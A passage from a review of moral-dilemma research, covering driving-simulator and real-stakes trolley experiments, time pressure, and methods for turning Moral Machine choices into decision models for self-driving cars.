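These results contrast with the large gap between text and virtual reality in the footbridge case. The driving dilemmas include no pushing, and participants had the same two options in every format. This contrast makes it less likely that virtual reality changes moral choices in general.

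### Numbers, ages and self-sacrifice

Nearly everyone steers towards the smaller group when they have four seconds to choose. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) tested 189 people, whose average age was 24, in a similar virtual car driving at 36 km/h. When one man stood in one lane and two or six men stood in the other, seven drivers hit the larger group. When the larger group had four men, 12 did. Everyone had the same four seconds, so the study can't show how a shorter deadline would affect their choices.

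Drivers also spared the younger person in each pair. To test whether this was because children are smaller than adults, the researchers included a kneeling man as tall as the child. Drivers still preferred to spare the child. They hit a standing man more often than a kneeling one, though, so posture or height also had some effect.

Most drivers mounted the pavement and killed one man there to save two or more in the street. The researchers had expected drivers to protect people on the pavement, who have not accepted the risks of stepping into the road. The pavement made a small difference to drivers' choices when there were only two men in the street, and almost none when there were three or more. Most drivers also spared a child in the street rather than an adult on the pavement.

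In the last set of trials, drivers could save a group of two to seven people by driving off a cliff. The choices best fitted a model in which most people switch to self-sacrifice once the group has five members. In a companion article, *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) call the willingness to self-sacrifice surprisingly high. Pucci and Gagliardi put it at 70% for groups of five to seven. The two companion articles both report 189 drivers from the same Osnabrück project, so they probably describe the same people, although Pucci and Gagliardi treat them as separate studies that agree.

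Driving off a virtual cliff is harmless, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people would really do it. Some of Faulhaber and colleagues' participants also said they had hit the group to stop the car, expecting injuries rather than deaths because it was moving so slowly. Self-sacrifice would probably have been more common if everyone had believed the people in the road would die. Faulhaber and colleagues also write that about half of the drivers would sacrifice themselves for a single person, but the smallest group in these trials had two people.

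Other simulations have produced very different rates of self-sacrifice. Pucci and Gagliardi describe one with 40 participants, in which about four in five sacrificed themselves when the alternative was to hit children. In another, none of the 15 participants sacrificed themselves.

### When drivers have two seconds

The preference for saving the larger group largely disappears in some simulator experiments with tighter time limits. In a 2020 experiment by Samuel and colleagues, which Pucci and Gagliardi also describe, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When five pedestrians were in their path and one was to the side, only 43% steered towards the one.

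Many of the drivers who seemed to refuse to sacrifice one person probably failed to react rather than made a moral choice. In a second scenario, drivers could avoid the five pedestrians without hitting anyone, yet only 62.5% did. Eye tracking showed that drivers rarely glanced left or right at the critical moment, so some may never have seen that they had a choice.

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested whether seeing the danger earlier helps. Their 31 students used a steering wheel, and the brakes didn't work. A bus and a truck stood one behind the other in the left lane. The researchers varied how far away the two vehicles first appeared, but the one at the back always pulled out into the driver's path when the driver was two seconds away. They counted sparing the bus as the utilitarian choice because a bus would normally carry more people.

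| Vehicles first visible | Spared the bus, bus in front | Spared the bus, truck in front | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s away | 65% | 23% | 44% |
| 5 s away | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| 7 s away | 90% | 32% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more time leads to more utilitarian choices. But the average was lower at seven seconds than at five, and it rose steadily with time only when the bus was in front. Drivers could then spare the bus by swerving right or going straight on. When the truck was in front, sparing the bus meant turning left, towards the other vehicles.

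Drivers swerved right about twice as often as left, as one might expect in a country where the right side leads off the road. Such a reflex could make a driver look utilitarian or not, depending on who was on which side. The drivers also faced the six situations in the same order and couldn't see any passengers, so the experiment is better evidence of how people avoid a collision than of how they value lives.

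### Choosing for a self-driving car

Other researchers have tested deadlines by asking people what a self-driving car should do. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which people saw drawings of two outcomes and picked one. Either the car killed one or more pedestrians, or it swerved or drove into a barrier and killed its passengers. Participants imagined themselves as a pedestrian, a passenger or an observer.

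In the first online study, with one pedestrian and one passenger, people sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time when they had five seconds and 36.5% of the time when they had 30 seconds. However, the researchers excluded anyone in the five-second group who took longer than seven seconds and anyone in the 30-second group who answered within seven seconds. These exclusions removed a quarter of the sample.

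The exclusions alone could produce a difference between the groups. Suppose the deadline changes nobody's choice, and half of the people in each group would naturally answer within seven seconds. If 20% of those quick people and 40% of the slower ones would sacrifice the pedestrian, the overall rate is 30%. The hurried group would have this rate if everyone in it answered in time. The unhurried group would have a rate of 40%, because its quick half would be excluded.

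The seventh study avoids this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people each made 84 choices, with a limit of 5 or 60 seconds per choice. Participants who ran out of time saw the dilemma again later, and the researchers excluded nobody. The table shows how often participants sacrificed the pedestrians, averaged over dilemmas with different numbers of people on each side.

| Imagined role | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
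|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

The hurried observers were further from 50% than the unhurried ones, which noise can't explain, so time pressure must have made them more likely to spare the pedestrians. Frank and colleagues suggest that hurried people fall back on a rule against harming innocent pedestrians, which they call deontological. Hurried participants may also have noticed the people in front of the car before the people inside it.

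The effect of the deadline is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. The analysis seems to treat the 10,752 choices as if each came from a different person, but the deadline varied only between two groups of about 64 people each. Each person imagined more than one role, and the role made a larger difference than the deadline. The number of people at risk made the largest difference of the three.

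Even so, people didn't simply protect themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, a later set of experiments on the same question, points out that most of Frank and colleagues' participants would sacrifice the passenger even when they imagined being one. This was true in the simple online dilemmas, but not in the laboratory averages.

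A more recent experiment found no clear effect of time (Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues, 2026, *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*). In it, 185 people read three dilemmas in which they were the passenger of a self-driving car that could either sacrifice them or kill three people crossing the road. Those who had at most seven seconds to answer after reading chose to sacrifice themselves 65% of the time on average, compared with 55% for those who had to wait at least 60 seconds and 59% for those with no limit.

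None of these differences was significant. The researchers had planned for only a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, because they had no funding and few staff. Their Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect of time by a factor of 3.6, which is moderate evidence. But the estimates were compatible with a deadline halving the odds of self-sacrifice or multiplying them by almost five.

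People in the hurried group were the most willing to sacrifice themselves for those on the road. *Who Should We Choose to Sacrifice, Self or Pedestrian?* (2023) reports a similar result. In this virtual-reality experiment, set on a mountain highway, 60 people had to sacrifice either themselves or a pedestrian. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, they sacrificed themselves more often when they had five seconds to decide than when they had 30. They also did so more often when the pedestrian was a child or a woman.

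So hurried people spared pedestrians more often in all three studies, although only two studies found a clear effect. This similarity is easy to miss because the researchers label the choices differently. Frank and colleagues call it deontological when a hurried person lets one passenger die to save one pedestrian, while Dalla Bona and colleagues call it utilitarian when a hurried passenger chooses to die to save three pedestrians. Both choices could come from drivers' learned habit of not hitting people in the road.

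Time pressure may also affect which motives influence a choice. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a 2023 study by Zhou and Zhu, who used a virtual-reality task to put some participants in a parental frame of mind. These participants hit a child less often than a control group did, but only when they had to decide fast. With more time, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Noise should have made the groups more alike, so this difference would reflect a change in values. But the experiment had only 88 participants, and the parental task had no significant effect overall, so the finding needs replication.

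## Do these answers predict what people do when someone is really hurt?

These answers predict behavior only weakly. People who gave more utilitarian answers to written dilemmas seem somewhat more likely to harm one person to spare several when the harm is real, but one well-known experiment found no significant link. All of the evidence comes from small harms, such as brief shocks, missed meals and lost dollars.

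In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) raised the concern that sacrificial dilemmas lack realism. Virtual reality makes a dilemma more vivid, but participants still know that nobody will get hurt. The most direct test of whether this matters is to make the harm real, or at least make people believe it is.

### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students at a Belgian university a version of the switch case with live animals. The students first rated how appropriate the sacrifice would be in ten written dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each came to a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed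 a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The timer started as soon as the explanation ended. No mouse got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of another 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they wouldn't press it. People were therefore more utilitarian when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, and they are usually more utilitarian in virtual reality than in hypothetical dilemmas too. The real gap may be larger, because students still undecided after 20 seconds were counted as refusing.

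Among the readers, those who had rated the ten sacrifices in the written dilemmas as more appropriate were more likely to say they would press the button, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a ratio of 1 would mean no link). Among the students who faced the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which wasn't significant. Psychopathic traits, empathy and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't significantly predict their choices either. However, those who had favoured sacrifice in the written dilemmas pressed the button sooner, doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

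It isn't clear how real the dilemma seemed to the students. The researchers consider the set-up convincing because only 12 students were certain that no shock would come and most felt very uncomfortable. But on average the students were 55% sure that the mice were safe, so for many of them the experiment must have been something between a real dilemma and a hypothetical one. Leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results.

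### The dispute over the missing link

The journal that published the mouse study later printed four commentaries on it. Evans and Brandt (2019) made the most damaging statistical point. The written answers significantly predicted choices in only one of the two groups, but this doesn't show that the link between answers and choices differed between the groups. When they tested that difference directly, it wasn't significant (p = 0.32), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by a factor of 3.47.

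The numbers in the original article support them. Only about 30 students refused to shock the single mouse, which is a small number to base a prediction on. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real-life odds ratio. That range includes 1, which would mean no link, but also the 2.14 found among the readers.

In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that they hadn't shown a difference between the links. They argued that the study was too small for Evans and Brandt's test but large enough for its main purpose, because it had a 97% chance of detecting a real-life link as strong as the hypothetical one. The width of the interval suggests that this chance was only a little over 50%.

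They also calculated that a stronger link in the hypothetical version was about 1.5 times more credible than no difference. This looks like a mistake, because the figure seems to come from dividing 5.11, which compares a stronger link with a weaker one, by 3.47, which compares no difference with any difference. On a common scale, the same results favour no difference over a stronger hypothetical link by about two to one.

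Plunkett and Greene (2019) criticised how the researchers used the written answers. The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately in each dilemma, and the main analysis concentrated on the rating of the sacrifice. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, because a choice depends on which option seems better. This difference predicted the real choices slightly better, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077), and a Bayesian analysis no longer favoured the absence of a link. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction discards information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds neither acceptable. It does, but both people are torn, so it would make sense to predict the same choice for them.

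Plunkett and Greene objected more broadly to expecting trolley problems to work as personality tests. They value the dilemmas because the contrast between cases, such as the switch and the footbridge, can reveal separate processes within the same person. They compare the criticism to complaining that a visual illusion doesn't measure how well people see. This is a defense of using trolley problems in theories of moral thinking, but also a concession that they may be poor guides to what a particular person will do.

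Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) also questioned whether predicting behaviour should be the aim. Few people will ever face a real trolley problem, but everyone judges other people's decisions, and hypothetical dilemmas show how they make those judgements. People tend to judge harshly those who sacrifice one person to save many, even though the mouse study suggests that most would do the same. Bostyn and Roets agreed that hypothetical dilemmas are useful for studying such judgements.

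### Meals for children

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) pointed out that they had already compared real and hypothetical trolley problems and found the opposite result. The victims in their 2014 experiment were children in a Ugandan orphanage who could lose a meal the researchers had allocated to them. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five children. In both the British and Chinese samples, fewer people clicked it when the meals were real.

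| Experiment | Harm | Made the sacrifice, real | Said they would, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse study, Belgian students | electric shock | 84% | 66% |
| Meals, British participants | lost meal | 80% | 91% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | lost meal | 49% | 73% |

Neither side's explanation fits all three rows. Colman and colleagues suggest that calm people overestimate how bad they will feel in the moment, so they press the button more readily than they expected. That would explain the mouse results but not the meal results. Bostyn and colleagues had suggested that people answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous. If looking virtuous means refusing to hurt anyone, this also fits only the mouse results.

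Bostyn and Roets replied that losing a free meal differs from being hurt. The children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, so they gained overall whatever the participants did. The children were also on another continent, and the consequences came weeks later. These differences might explain the opposite results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which difference matters. For now, there is no good reason to assume that real stakes shift people's choices in any one direction.

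In 2015 Gold, Pulford and Colman used the meals again to compare what people did with what they thought was right. Some participants could click a switch, as before. Others faced a version of the footbridge case, where they could save five children's meals by dragging a photograph of another child into the path of the threat. As in hypothetical studies, more people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph. But the share of people who made the sacrifice didn't differ significantly between the two versions. People's judgements of what was right were still related to what they did, but they apparently considered other things too, and some may have dragged the photograph while believing it was wrong.

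Colman and colleagues complain that the mouse study has no comparable measure, because the researchers never asked the students whether pressing the button was right. The criticism is fair, since the researchers could compare what people did with what others said they would do, but not with what people thought they should do.

They also object to deceiving participants, because students who have heard of the fake electric shocks in Stanley Milgram's experiments may doubt that the shocks in later studies are real. Bostyn and Roets answered that suspicion depends on how believable a design is, whether or not the researchers are lying, and that they had measured participants' suspicion. Experimenters can also avoid the problem by delivering real shocks.

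### Shocks to people

In the mouse article, Bostyn and colleagues ruled out human victims because people would have to consent to the shocks, and a voluntary victim is no longer the innocent bystander of the trolley problem. A larger team led by Bostyn later accepted this drawback. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in which people working with the experimenters received real, painful shocks.

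Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes an experiment in which participants answered a set of written dilemmas and, two weeks later, entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a shock if the participant did nothing. To spare them, the participant had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder.

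This time the written answers did predict behaviour, "moderately" according to the journal article's abstract, although Bostyn's own essay describes the connection as "only very modest". Even a correlation of 0.3, which psychologists conventionally call moderate, would account for only 9% of the differences between people. The mouse study's wide interval is also compatible with a link of about that size. The results most likely conflict because the link exists but is weak, and the mouse study was too small to detect it.

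The first of the two studies also varied how close participants had to get to the person they sacrificed. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the article with 438 participants, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) describe this as a comparison between "personal" action at close range and "impersonal" action from a distance. Distance made no significant difference to participants' choices. Pressing a button on someone's shoulder takes very little force, however, so this result and the dragged photographs may not mean that the contrast between switch and footbridge disappears when people have to act. In the written dilemmas used by Greene, Cushman and colleagues, physical distance didn't matter either, but pushing someone with one's own muscles did. An experimenter would have to require something like a shove to test whether that effect holds when the consequences are real.

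In the second study, the sex of the possible victims also had no significant effect. In driving simulators, people tend to spare women, but mainly when the choice is between one person and another. A difference in the number of victims may outweigh this mild preference.

### Choosing twice

After the first decision, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to share the harm more equally. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

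Over two rounds, a participant can distribute the shocks in four ways.

| First choice | Second choice | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirect | Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A participant who redirects the shock in one round but not the other gives each person exactly one shock. That is one more shock in total than redirecting both times. The usual labels describe such a participant badly, because the participant would count as utilitarian in one round and deontological in the other while following the same principle of fairness in both.

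Switching may not always mean accepting more harm, either. If a second shock feels much worse than the first, because the person is already sore or frightened, three people who each get one shock might suffer less in total than one person who gets two.

Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision didn't help predict their second. This can be true even though two thirds of participants repeated their choice. Suppose that 79 people in 100 redirect the shock in each round, and that the second choice has nothing to do with the first. Then 62 would redirect twice and 4 would do nothing twice, so 66 would repeat their choice and 34 would switch. Random variation alone would therefore produce about as much switching as the experiment found. The main evidence that fairness caused the switching is what participants said afterwards, and people don't always explain their own choices accurately.

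Their other reasons also went beyond counting victims or refusing to do harm. Some thought pain is easier to bear in company, so the pair would suffer less than a person sitting alone. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate, much like the Japanese students who were reluctant to pull the lever. In a standard analysis, all of these people would count as deontologists if they did nothing. But the person who worries about loneliness is weighing outcomes, and disagrees with the researchers about which outcome is worse. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin made the same criticism of the CNI model.

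### Money on the tracks

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the victims with other people's money. He recruited 301 people online who had answered hypothetical trolley problems for him four to five years earlier. Each began with a one-dollar bonus. They saw 15 pictures of a trolley approaching a fork, with zero, one, three or five bags of money on each track, and decided for each one whether to pull a lever. Each bag was another participant's bonus. Dickinson chose one picture and one decision-maker at random and carried out that person's choice. The decision-maker kept their own dollar, but some of the others lost theirs.

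People who had consistently given utilitarian answers years before were 13 percentage points more likely to do so again with real money. But this comparison includes pictures in which one track was empty, so nobody had to sacrifice anything. In the pictures with money on both tracks, the difference shrank to 7 points and was no longer significant, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.058).

Dickinson's subgroup percentages show why the link is hard to interpret. When there was money on both tracks, 261 of the 301 participants minimised the loss every time. Only 14 people ever left the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses than it destroyed. At least 26 of the remaining 40 must therefore have pulled the lever when doing so destroyed more bonuses than it saved, which is neither a utilitarian nor a deontological response. They may have been careless, confused or mischievous, like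 some of those who steered a virtual trolley into five people.

Carelessness could also explain part of the link across the years, since someone who rushes through one survey may well rush through the next. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a test for hasty answers, made fewer choices of this kind. Dickinson's experiment is good evidence that people answer trolley-like questions somewhat consistently over several years. But refusals were so rare that the experiment can't show much about whether people who refuse to sacrifice someone in a survey would also refuse in reality.

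### Can a small harm stand in for a death?

Experiments with small harms probably reproduce some patterns in life-and-death decisions and change others. Colman and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people judge hypothetical trolley problems about money in much the same way as problems about death. That supports using small harms to find out which features of a case matter, but it doesn't show how many people would make the sacrifice. The rule against killing is much stronger than any rule against giving someone a brief shock, so an experiment with shocks may make people look more willing to sacrifice others than they would be if lives were at stake. The lack of any serious risk of prison or lifelong guilt in a laboratory would have the same effect.

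The experiments with mice and human volunteers also differ from the trolley problem. The mice, like the people on the tracks, hadn't agreed to take part, but many people care less about mice than about humans. The people with electrodes on their wrists had agreed, which may have made it easier to choose one of them. Participants could share the harm among the volunteers only because it was small and repeatable. A driver whose brakes fail can't make up for one death by sparing the same sort of person next time. The results on fairness are more relevant to people who repeatedly allocate burdens, such as managers who assign unpopular shifts.

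The effect of a deadline on such choices is largely untested. Every student in the mouse experiment had 20 seconds to decide, so there was no unhurried group for comparison. Researchers have set time limits on decisions to make real donations or pay to punish others, but those decisions didn't involve choosing between two sets of victims.

Bostyn's set-up with human volunteers could fill this gap if half the participants had three seconds to decide and the other half had a minute. Participants should have to press one of two buttons, so that freezing doesn't count as a refusal. The experiment would also need a sacrifice that most people refuse when they have time. More random choices would then raise acceptance, whereas dual-process theory predicts that time pressure lowers it. Most people accepted the sacrifice in the experiment with the mice, so either effect would lower acceptance there.

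## How can human choices be turned into a model for a machine?

Researchers usually ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes, estimate how much weight those people give to each feature of the victims, and have a machine pick the outcome with the higher total weight. These models predict most choices about self-driving cars and kidney patients. But the weights depend on the options people were offered, and the method relies on people giving the same answers on another day, which they sometimes don't.

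### Forty million forced choices

The largest set of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, the website that also supplied the trolley answers from 42 countries. In its main mode, visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed the car either staying on course and killing one group or swerving and killing another. Visitors clicked the picture of the outcome they preferred, with no time limit.

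Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit people, and high or low social status. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. The website also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice.

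With so many features changing at once, the researchers needed a way to isolate each one. For age, they calculated

effect of youth = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

averaged over the combinations of the other features. Suppose people spare the young group in 80% of dilemmas between two sets of pedestrians and in 70% of those that involve passengers. They then spare the old group in 20% and 30%, so the differences are 0.60 and 0.40. If both kinds of dilemma count equally, the average effect is 0.50.

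The preference for sparing the young over the old was 0.49. Young groups always faced older ones, so this means that visitors spared the young about three times out of four. The preference for inaction was only 0.06, so they let the car stay on course about 53% of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers were weak.

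The size of these effects depends on the mix of dilemmas in the experiment. Awad and colleagues note that adding dilemmas between two groups of the same kind, such as young against young, would roughly halve the effects of age, gender and similar features. In those dilemmas a young group dies whatever the visitor chooses, so age can't influence the result. An effect of 0.49 therefore applies to the mix of dilemmas on this website and wouldn't carry over to a different one.

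The averages also don't show how much people disagree. An effect of about 0.5 could mean that everyone spares the young three times out of four, or that half of people always do and the other half don't care about age. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and stronger in one that included Latin America. As with the trolley answers, the visitors may not represent their countries. Still, men and women, rich and poor, and religious and non-religious visitors all had preferences in the same direction.

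### When people can choose equality

Moral Machine visitors could not say that the car should ignore a feature. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave some people that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about general policies, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. About half had only those two options, and 87.7% of them chose to save women. The others could also say that cars should treat men's and women's lives equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of victims.

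Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made the third option more attractive. The other two options mention killing and "treat equally" does not, although a car that ignores age will still kill somebody. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% social status. On obeying the law, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who do.

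The reply also included data from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The middle position, which valued both groups equally, was the most common for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, the number of victims or obeying the law. Only the result for social status clearly contradicted the forced choices, in which visitors had favoured high-status people. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which probably drew the final positions towards those choices.

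The two teams' data agree fairly well about gender and social status, and conflict mainly about age. Forced choices about gender seem to measure a tie-breaker, because most people save women if they have to choose but would rather the car ignored gender. A machine trained only on forced choices would treat this tie-breaker as a policy people want.

An instruction to treat people equally is incomplete, because the car must still hit somebody. Bigman and Gray suggest relying on features of the situation, such as the number of victims. When they asked 993 Americans which car to allow on the road, 89.9% preferred one that used only such features to one that also considered age, gender and status.

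### Turning answers into votes

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could make the choice itself. It works in four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes. The system describes an outcome with 23 features, such as the number of girls or male doctors and whether they are passengers.
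2. Estimate 23 weights for each person. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Average everyone's weights, because a car can't consult a million separate models in an emergency.
4. In a dilemma, choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

For the second step, the researchers assume that a person prefers outcome X to outcome Z with probability

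P(X over Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It is 84% if X scores one point higher and 98% if X scores two points higher. Apart from the exact shape of the curve, this is the value-of-life model with more features.

The researchers proved that the fourth step gives the same result as many kinds of vote, provided the voters' rankings follow the average weights plus random noise. The option with the highest score then wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions, so the designers don't have to choose between them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended this approach to a criterion under which one option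 beats another if a majority prefers it. It left open how to stop people from manipulating the result by answering strategically.

The proof doesn't guarantee that real voters would choose the same outcome, because averaging the weights can overrule a majority. Suppose outcome A scores one point higher than B for two people, and B scores three points higher for a third. A would usually win a vote by two to one. But A's average lead over B is (1 + 1 − 3) / 3 = −1/3, so the system chooses B.

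Such conflicts seem to be rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes each, the average weights gave the same winner as a simulated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This suggests that the third step loses little information, but the test didn't check whether the individual models were right about the people they represent.

The models of individual people probably weren't very accurate, because each person gave an average of only about 14 answers, and many different sets of 23 weights will usually fit 14 answers equally well. In simulations with 20 voters and five possible outcomes, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% with 100. Some of the same researchers later applied the method to distributing donated food. Many participants in that project answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted roughly 90% of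 their choices.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that some visitors may have answered without much thought, but expect most of this noise to cancel out across voters. That should be largely true of random mistakes, but not of mistakes that many voters share. If most people overlook the passengers when they answer quickly, for example, the average weights will undervalue passengers.

When the system averages people's weights, inconsistent people also have less influence. The model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so given enough answers, it assigns smaller weights to someone who often contradicts themselves than to someone who follows a strict rule.

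### Learning from a few answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with the shortage of answers by assuming that members of a group, such as a country, resemble each other. They replaced the Moral Machine's individual characters with 18 more abstract features, such as "old", "female" and "doctor". Their model has two levels, the group and the person:

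weights of one person ~ Normal(group's average weights, spread within the group)

The difference between the two outcomes' scores then sets the probability of each choice, as in the value-of-life model.

A computer estimates both levels together, using everyone's answers to estimate the group's typical weights and each person's own answers to adjust the estimate for that person. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1, and one person's few answers suggest a weight of 3. If the group's average counts three times as much as those few answers, the estimate is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 4 = 1.5. If the person answers more questions and those answers also suggest a weight of 3, the estimate moves towards 3.

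The model can also learn that some weights are correlated. People who especially value babies probably also value pregnant women, so a person's answer about one is evidence of how they value the other.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues used eight answers from each person to predict five more. The predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128. A version that modeled each person separately didn't improve, because it couldn't learn from the others. But because the model learns from the group, it makes people with unusual views look more conventional than they are, especially if they have answered only a few questions.

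### Finding what a simple model leaves out

All these models add up the values of separate features. They leave out any effect that depends on a combination of features unless a researcher thinks to include it. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to find the missing combinations. A neural network can learn complicated patterns without being told which features matter, but its thousands of parameters are hard to interpret. The researchers fitted a network and a simple model with 22 parameters to 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. They looked for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differed most.

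In a data set this large, the biggest gaps between the simple model and the data are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. The network predicted 17% for the unusual dilemma, so researchers who compare the simple model with the network instead of the data avoid trying to explain a result that is probably noise.

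The network revealed a fault in the simple model. In the five dilemmas where the two disagreed most, a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The simple model predicted that 64% to 75% of people would choose to kill the person, but only 20% to 37% did. The model added a penalty for crossing illegally to a penalty for swerving, and the sum outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate preference for humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They then repeated the process with other features and combinations.

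| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing | 63.0% |
| Values of the victims | 71.9% |
| Both (the simple model) | 75.6% |
| Both, with the added features and combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The additions raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but without them a machine would sometimes kill a jaywalker to save a cat. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe to use, because a few terrible mistakes hardly affect it.

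Agrawal and colleagues confirmed some of the subtler patterns in new experiments. When the alternative was to save a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. They also tended to penalize children less for crossing illegally when the children had no adult with them. A model with a fixed penalty for illegal crossing can't represent that difference.

### People who change their answers

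The last row of the table is the upper limit on accuracy. Even someone who knew the most common answer to every dilemma would be wrong about one choice in five, partly because people disagree with each other and perhaps also because the same person may answer a dilemma differently at different times. These two causes can't be separated in the Moral Machine data because visitors rarely saw the same dilemma twice. The method for calculating average effects assumes that a person would always give the same answer to the same dilemma.

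Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption with choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, their weight and the hours they could work afterwards.

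People contradicted their own usual choice about 1% of the time or less on three pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for sacrificial dilemmas, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

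People don't seem to have changed their answers because they rushed. Leaving out the quick answers didn't make the rest more consistent. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a person's usual choice were slower. For one pair they took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when a model of their preferences gave the two patients similar scores. The drift-diffusion model predicts both the slower answers and the more frequent changes.

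The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient, across all possible pairs. The figures below are for their linear models in the larger study.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, two different sessions | 82.7% |
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, two different sessions | 89.3% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 77.7% |

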